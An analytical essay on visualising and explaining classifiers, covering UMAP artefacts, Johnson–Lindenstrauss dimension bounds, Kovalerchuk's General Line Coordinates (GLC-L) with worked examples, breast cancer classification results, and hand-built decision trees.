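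A project to sequence the genomes of a million American volunteers published a well-known UMAP plot of its data, coloured by the volunteers' self-reported race. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), the neat clusters were an artefact of UMAP, and the figure included no warning about this.

The same paper points out that clusters and outliers can change when someone reruns the software on the same data, and argues that analysts should be able to see this instability. Running the software several times is worthwhile because a cluster that disappears is suspect. But a cluster that keeps coming back may still be spurious, since a map can be extremely stable even when its pattern is only noise.

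### How many dimensions are enough?

*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* bases a more general argument against point maps on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. This theorem is about how far one can reduce the number of dimensions while roughly preserving distances. In the chapter's version, it is possible to map any $m$ points into $k$ dimensions and change every squared distance by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ if

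$$k>\frac{8\ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The chapter concludes that keeping distance errors within about 30% for just ten points would need over 1,900 dimensions. Its own formula gives much smaller numbers. The error $\varepsilon$ applies to squared distances, so the errors in the distances themselves are smaller:

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest error in a distance | Dimensions for 10 points |
|---|---|---|
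| 0.1 | 5% | about 1,842 |
| 0.3 | 16% | about 205 |
| 0.51 | 30% | about 71 |

The chapter's figure is close to the one for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is a far stricter requirement than an error of 30%.

Treating the formula as a minimum is a more serious mistake, because the lemma gives a sufficient number of dimensions and fewer may be enough. Any two points lie on a line, any three lie on a plane, and any ten fit into nine dimensions without error. The breast cancer data have only nine features, so nine dimensions are enough for any number of samples.

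Showing that a certain number of dimensions is necessary requires a lower bound. Larsen and Nelson (2016) prove in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* that, for some sets of $n$ points, every mapping needs a number of dimensions at least proportional to $\log(\varepsilon^2 n)/\varepsilon^2$. They don't give the constant of proportionality, so their result can't produce a figure like 1,900. For ten points, their theorem also applies only when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.58, so it doesn't cover 0.3.

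Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved a matching upper bound. For the hardest sets of $n$ points with $d$ features, the number of dimensions needed is therefore, up to a constant factor, the smallest of $d$, $n-1$ and $\log(2+\varepsilon^2n)/\varepsilon^2$.

The chapter is still right that a flat map can't preserve the distances in every dataset, and a much simpler example proves it. Three samples that are all equally different from one another can go at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If a fourth sample differs from each of them by that same amount, no point on the page is the right distance from all three corners. The closest arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides.

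A flat map of the breast cancer data may still be accurate, because the lower bounds apply to the hardest sets of points. If two combinations of features account for nearly all the variation in a dataset, a flat map of it will be quite accurate. A classifier also only has to put benign and malignant samples on different sides of a boundary, which doesn't require preserving the distances between them.

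### A line for every sample

The axes of an ordinary plot are at right angles, so only two fit on a flat page. In Kovalerchuk's General Line Coordinates, the axes can instead point in any direction, sit side by side or overlap, and a line joins a sample's values on all of them. Parallel coordinates, which AutoAIViz uses to show pipelines, are one example.

The version for building classifiers is called GLC-L, where the second L stands for "linear". Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets (2017), in *Constructing Interactive Visual Classification, Clustering and Dimension Reduction Models for n-D Data*, describe how it draws a weighted sum of the features:

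1. Rescale the weights so that each weight $k_i$ is between −1 and 1.
2. Give each feature an angle from the horizontal, $Q_i=\arccos|k_i|$.
3. For each sample, draw a segment for each feature at that feature's angle, with a length equal to the sample's value. The segment leans right if the weight is positive and left if it is negative.
4. Join the segments end to end.
5. Mark how far across the page the last segment ends.

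Suppose a sample has the values (1, 0.8, 1.2, 1) and the weights are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.8:

| Value | Weight | Angle | Distance across | Distance up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0° | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 90° | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 36.9° | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 2.1 | 2.67 |

The line ends 2.1 units across, which is exactly the weighted sum:

$$0.5(1)+1(0.8)+0(1.2)+0.8(1)=2.1$$

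This always works because a segment of length $x_i$ at an angle of $\arccos k_i$ covers a horizontal distance of $k_ix_i$. The software classifies the sample by comparing the end point with a threshold. If the threshold is 2, this sample falls to the right of it.

The drawing is lossless because someone who knows the angles can measure the segments and recover all four values. The classification loses information because it uses only the horizontal position of the end point. This reduces the sample to one number, fewer than the two coordinates of a point on a map. The horizontal axis of GLC-L is a weighted sum of features, as a PCA axis is, although the chapter praises General Line Coordinates for avoiding the artificial axes of PCA.

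The rest of the line can still show that a sample is unusual. Suppose another sample has the values (1, 0.8, 5, 1). The third feature has a weight of zero, so this sample's line also ends 2.1 units across, and the model classifies the two samples the same way. But the second line rises to 6.47 instead of 2.67. If no other sample looks like that, a doctor has a reason to doubt the classification. A t-SNE map might have hidden the difference by putting this sample in the middle of a cluster. Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets suggest drawing an outline around each class's lines and distrusting the model for samples whose lines fall outside both outlines.

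### How much of the model does a person build?

The software finds the weights by trying random sets, measuring how many samples each set classifies correctly, and keeping the best. In one run on the breast cancer data, 50 rounds took 3.3 seconds and produced a model that correctly classified 96.56% of samples not used in training.

The user can then adjust the model. She can slide the threshold left or right while the software recalculates the errors, or mark off the zone where the two classes overlap and redraw only the samples in it. She can change a feature's weight by rotating its segment. A feature whose segment is almost vertical has little effect on the sum, and she can remove it by clicking on the segment. For the samples in the overlapping zone, Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets removed one of the nine features this way without losing accuracy.

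Moving the threshold is the most important of these choices, because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. The researchers show the same model with two thresholds. One puts a single malignant sample on the wrong side, while the other puts no malignant samples there but has lower overall accuracy. A doctor should make this decision, and the drawing lets her see which samples it affects. But she could also make it with a slider and two numbers, one for missed cancers and one for false alarms.

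The model is built less visually than it seems, because a random search sets the weights without using the drawing, and the person mostly corrects the result. The study also doesn't compare people's adjustments with what a longer search would have found.

### The breast cancer results

The chapter reports three results for the breast cancer data. The 2017 paper adds a fourth, which is a better test of the weighted sum:

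| Model | Result | Tested on new samples? | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (GLC-L) | 1 malignant sample on the wrong side | No | Partly |
| Weighted sum, ten random splits | 96.96% correct on average | Yes | Partly |
| Rule with three rectangles | 93.60% correct | No | Yes |
| Neural network reading the drawings | 97.22% correct | Yes | No |

One error among 239 malignant samples is weaker evidence than it seems, because the count comes from a drawing of the entire dataset, including the samples that the software used to find the weights. The count also leaves out benign samples classified as malignant. Any classifier can catch every cancer if its threshold moves far enough, so the number of missed cancers means little without the number of false alarms.

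For each of the ten splits, the software found the weights from 70% of the samples and tested them on the other 30%, about 205 samples. Its average accuracy was 96.96%, or about six errors per split. Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets compare this with 96.995% in earlier work for the support vector machine, an established method. They also say that their best split, at 98.04%, beat that figure. Comparing their best split with the other method's average isn't fair, and that split had only about two fewer errors than their own average. Their more modest claim, that GLC-L can compete with standard methods on these data, is well supported.

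The rule with rectangles comes from a different drawing, Shifted Paired Coordinates, which splits the features into pairs, gives each pair its own small scatterplot, and joins a sample's points from plot to plot. For example, a sample with values (3, 2, 1, 4, 2, 6) becomes the points (3, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 6) in three neighbouring plots. The rule puts a sample in one class if its values for features 8 and 9 fall inside one rectangle and its values for features 6 and 7 fall outside two others. All remaining samples go in the other class.

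A doctor could check this rule by hand, because it uses only four of the nine features and each rectangle sets a range for two of them. The 93.60% accuracy was measured on all the data, including the samples used to find the rectangles, so accuracy on new patients could be lower. The chapter says that overlapping lines hid the pattern, and that an algorithm found the rectangles by searching through many possible drawings, after which people could see them in the picture.

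For the neural network, the software drew each sample as a separate GLC-L image, and a convolutional network learned to classify the images. The 97.22% comes from ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests a network on each part after training it on the other nine. In *Deep Learning of 2-D Images Representing n-D Data in General Line Coordinates*, Dovhalets, Kovalerchuk and colleagues (2018) explain that they used cross-validation to choose the best of 20 random sets of angles, and kept a fifth of the data for a final check. If 97.22% is the score of the best set, it is probably a little too high.

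Even at face value, the network outperforms the plain weighted sum by about a quarter of a percentage point, or two samples in 683. Getting that improvement means accepting a black box, as with VLAIR.

The network's accuracy can also depend on drawing choices that have no medical meaning. In preliminary tests on one dataset, Dovhalets and colleagues raised average accuracy from 63% to 73% by replacing the thinnest lines with thicker ones. When they enlarged the images from 100 by 100 pixels to 300 by 300, accuracy fell from 73% to 51% because the network failed to learn.

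For their main experiments they used images of 50 by 50 pixels, which also makes it doubtful that the drawings were still lossless. If nine equal segments ran straight from corner to corner of such an image, each would be only about eight pixels long but would have to show any of ten different scores. The chapter does add the condition that the images must not be compressed.

If a weighted sum counts as an explanation, it is the best compromise of the three models, because the easiest one to read has not been tested on new samples and the one with the highest tested accuracy can't be read.

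### Too many lines

A GLC-L drawing of all the breast cancer data contains 683 lines of nine segments each, 6,147 segments in total. According to the chapter, the lines cover one another and make patterns hard to see. Drawing one sample per image removes the overlap, but then nobody can see the classes as a whole. Zooming in on the zone around the threshold leaves fewer lines, but they belong to the samples that are hardest to tell apart.

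Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets also draw one class above the horizontal axis and the other, as a mirror image, below it. The two classes look very different, partly because of this mirroring. Someone has to know the diagnosis to decide which side a line goes on, so only the horizontal positions of the end points, not the vertical separation, are evidence that the model can tell the classes apart.

Two histograms of the weighted sum, one for each class, would show those positions without overlapping lines. For a single patient, a bar chart of the products $k_ix_i$ would show what each feature contributed. Cleveland and McGill's ranking suggests that people would read the bar chart more accurately than a GLC-L drawing, because the bars start from a common line, while the drawing's segments are tilted and each starts where the last one ended. The drawing's advantage is that it shows the original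 values and their contributions together, for many samples at once.

There is only weak evidence that people see more in these drawings. Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets compared GLC-L with parallel coordinates on images of handwritten zeros and ones, and judged that GLC-L showed the two classes more clearly. But the software had already chosen the GLC-L angles to separate the classes, while the parallel coordinates showed the data without any model. The chapter also mentions experiments in which people found patterns more easily in a star-shaped version of General Line Coordinates than in ordinary star charts or parallel coordinates. Those experiments compared drawings only with other drawings, so they don't show that any drawing is better than a table.

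### Is a weighted sum an explanation?

The strongest argument against GLC-L comes from the chapter itself. Adding up unlike features, such as blood pressure and temperature, has no meaning in medicine, according to the chapter, so a model that does this offers at best a quasi-explanation, in terms foreign to the doctor. GLC-L does this. The breast cancer features are all scored from 1 to 10, which avoids the problem of different units, but half a point of one cell characteristic plus a point of another is still not a medical quantity.

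Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai reply that software can convert the weighted sum into rules. Suppose a model with two features, $a$ and $b$, calls a sample malignant if $0.5a+b$ is at least 6. On a plot, the boundary is a sloping line, and the software replaces it with a staircase. If the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, six rules give exactly the same answers as the sum:

| The sample is malignant if $a$ is at least | and $b$ is at least |
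|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |

A doctor whose patient scores 4 and 5 sees only the rule that applies, which is that both scores are at least 4. She doesn't need to know the weights. According to the chapter, the full set of rules can be very large, but the software can work out each rule when someone needs it.

This reply partly succeeds, because the rule is in the doctor's terms and she can compare it with what she knows. But if she asks why the limit is 4, the only answer is that $a/2 + b$ has to reach 6, which brings back the sum. A patient who scores 6 and 5 also satisfies three of the six rules, so the software has to choose which reason to give, and the doctor learns nothing about the disease from that choice. With nine features, there would be far more rules and more overlap between them. In the chapter's terms, the rules make the model explainable,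 but the model is explained only when the doctor's medical knowledge gives her a reason to accept it.

The conversion also raises the question of whether the doctor needs the drawing, since the software could produce a rule from any linear model, including one that nobody has drawn. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) extends the idea with versions of GLC-L that produce rules from "hyperblocks". A hyperblock is a box in many dimensions, which amounts to a list of ranges, one for each feature. The paper also presents a version for classes that a weighted sum can't separate.

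Even the chapter's example of two classes that cross needs such a version. GLC-L can't separate them because no straight line can. The 2017 paper suggests replacing each feature with a curved function of it, such as its square, but that doesn't help either. In the small dataset used earlier, $x$ and $y$ each take the values 0, 1, 3 and 4 in both classes. Whatever the two functions are, their sum therefore has the same average in class A as in class B, so no threshold on the sum can fully separate the classes.

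### Decision trees built by hand

Older systems gave the person a larger part in building the model. In 1999 Mihael Ankerst and colleagues presented a program for building decision trees on the screen. For each feature, it arranged the cases in order of their values and showed each case as a pixel coloured by class. A good place to split the data appeared as a change of colour. The user chose a feature and a split, then did the same for each resulting group. Even people who didn't know the data built trees that were smaller than those from automatic methods and about as accurate.

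In 2001 Malcolm Ware and colleagues let users build a decision tree by drawing shapes around groups of cases on scatterplots of two features. The cases inside a shape went down one branch and the rest down another. Users without expertise in the subject often matched the automatic methods when a few features were enough for good predictions, but the automatic methods did better when the answer depended on interactions among many features.

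These are purer examples of the fourth kind than GLC-L, because a person finds each split by looking. Ankerst's trees also need no conversion, since every question in them is about an original feature, whereas a shape with sloping sides is harder to put into words. Each method is limited by what its display shows. With the crossing classes, Ankerst's coloured pixels would show both classes mixed together at every value of $x$ and of $y$, so a person would see no obvious first split. Ware's scatterplot would show the X, but neither display would reveal a pattern that appears only when three features are considered together.

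GLC-L shows all the features at once, but the limit remains because the lines overlap and the model is only a sum. The breast cancer data are also easy to classify. Many different methods get about 97% of cases right, and the rectangle rule got 93.60% with four features. According to Ware's results, people can build a good classifier by hand from ordinary scatterplots under these conditions.

Software can also suggest the next step and leave the decision to a person. Muehlbacher (2018), in *Human oriented statistical modeling*, describes a system for regression models that ranks the variables a user might add and plots how each relates to the quantity they want to predict. Experts from the energy sector said that it saved them a great deal of effort and made the models more transparent. This evidence comes from a case study and users' opinions, as does most of the evidence for the AutoML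 tools. The division of work is still sensible, because the software does the searching and the expert can reject a variable that predicts well for a bad reason.

Kovalerchuk's recent work aims to give more control to people who are not data scientists. In *General Line Coordinates in 3D*, Martinez and Kovalerchuk (2024) combine three kinds of line drawing in a three-dimensional display, which they present as a way for such users to develop models as a "self-service". They argue that patterns are more distinct in three dimensions and that users can turn the drawing to find the best view. Turning it may help with overlapping lines, but it also gives users many more views, and with enough views, even random data will seem to show a pattern in some of them. A doctor who finds a promising rule this way should test it on patients whose data were not in the drawing.
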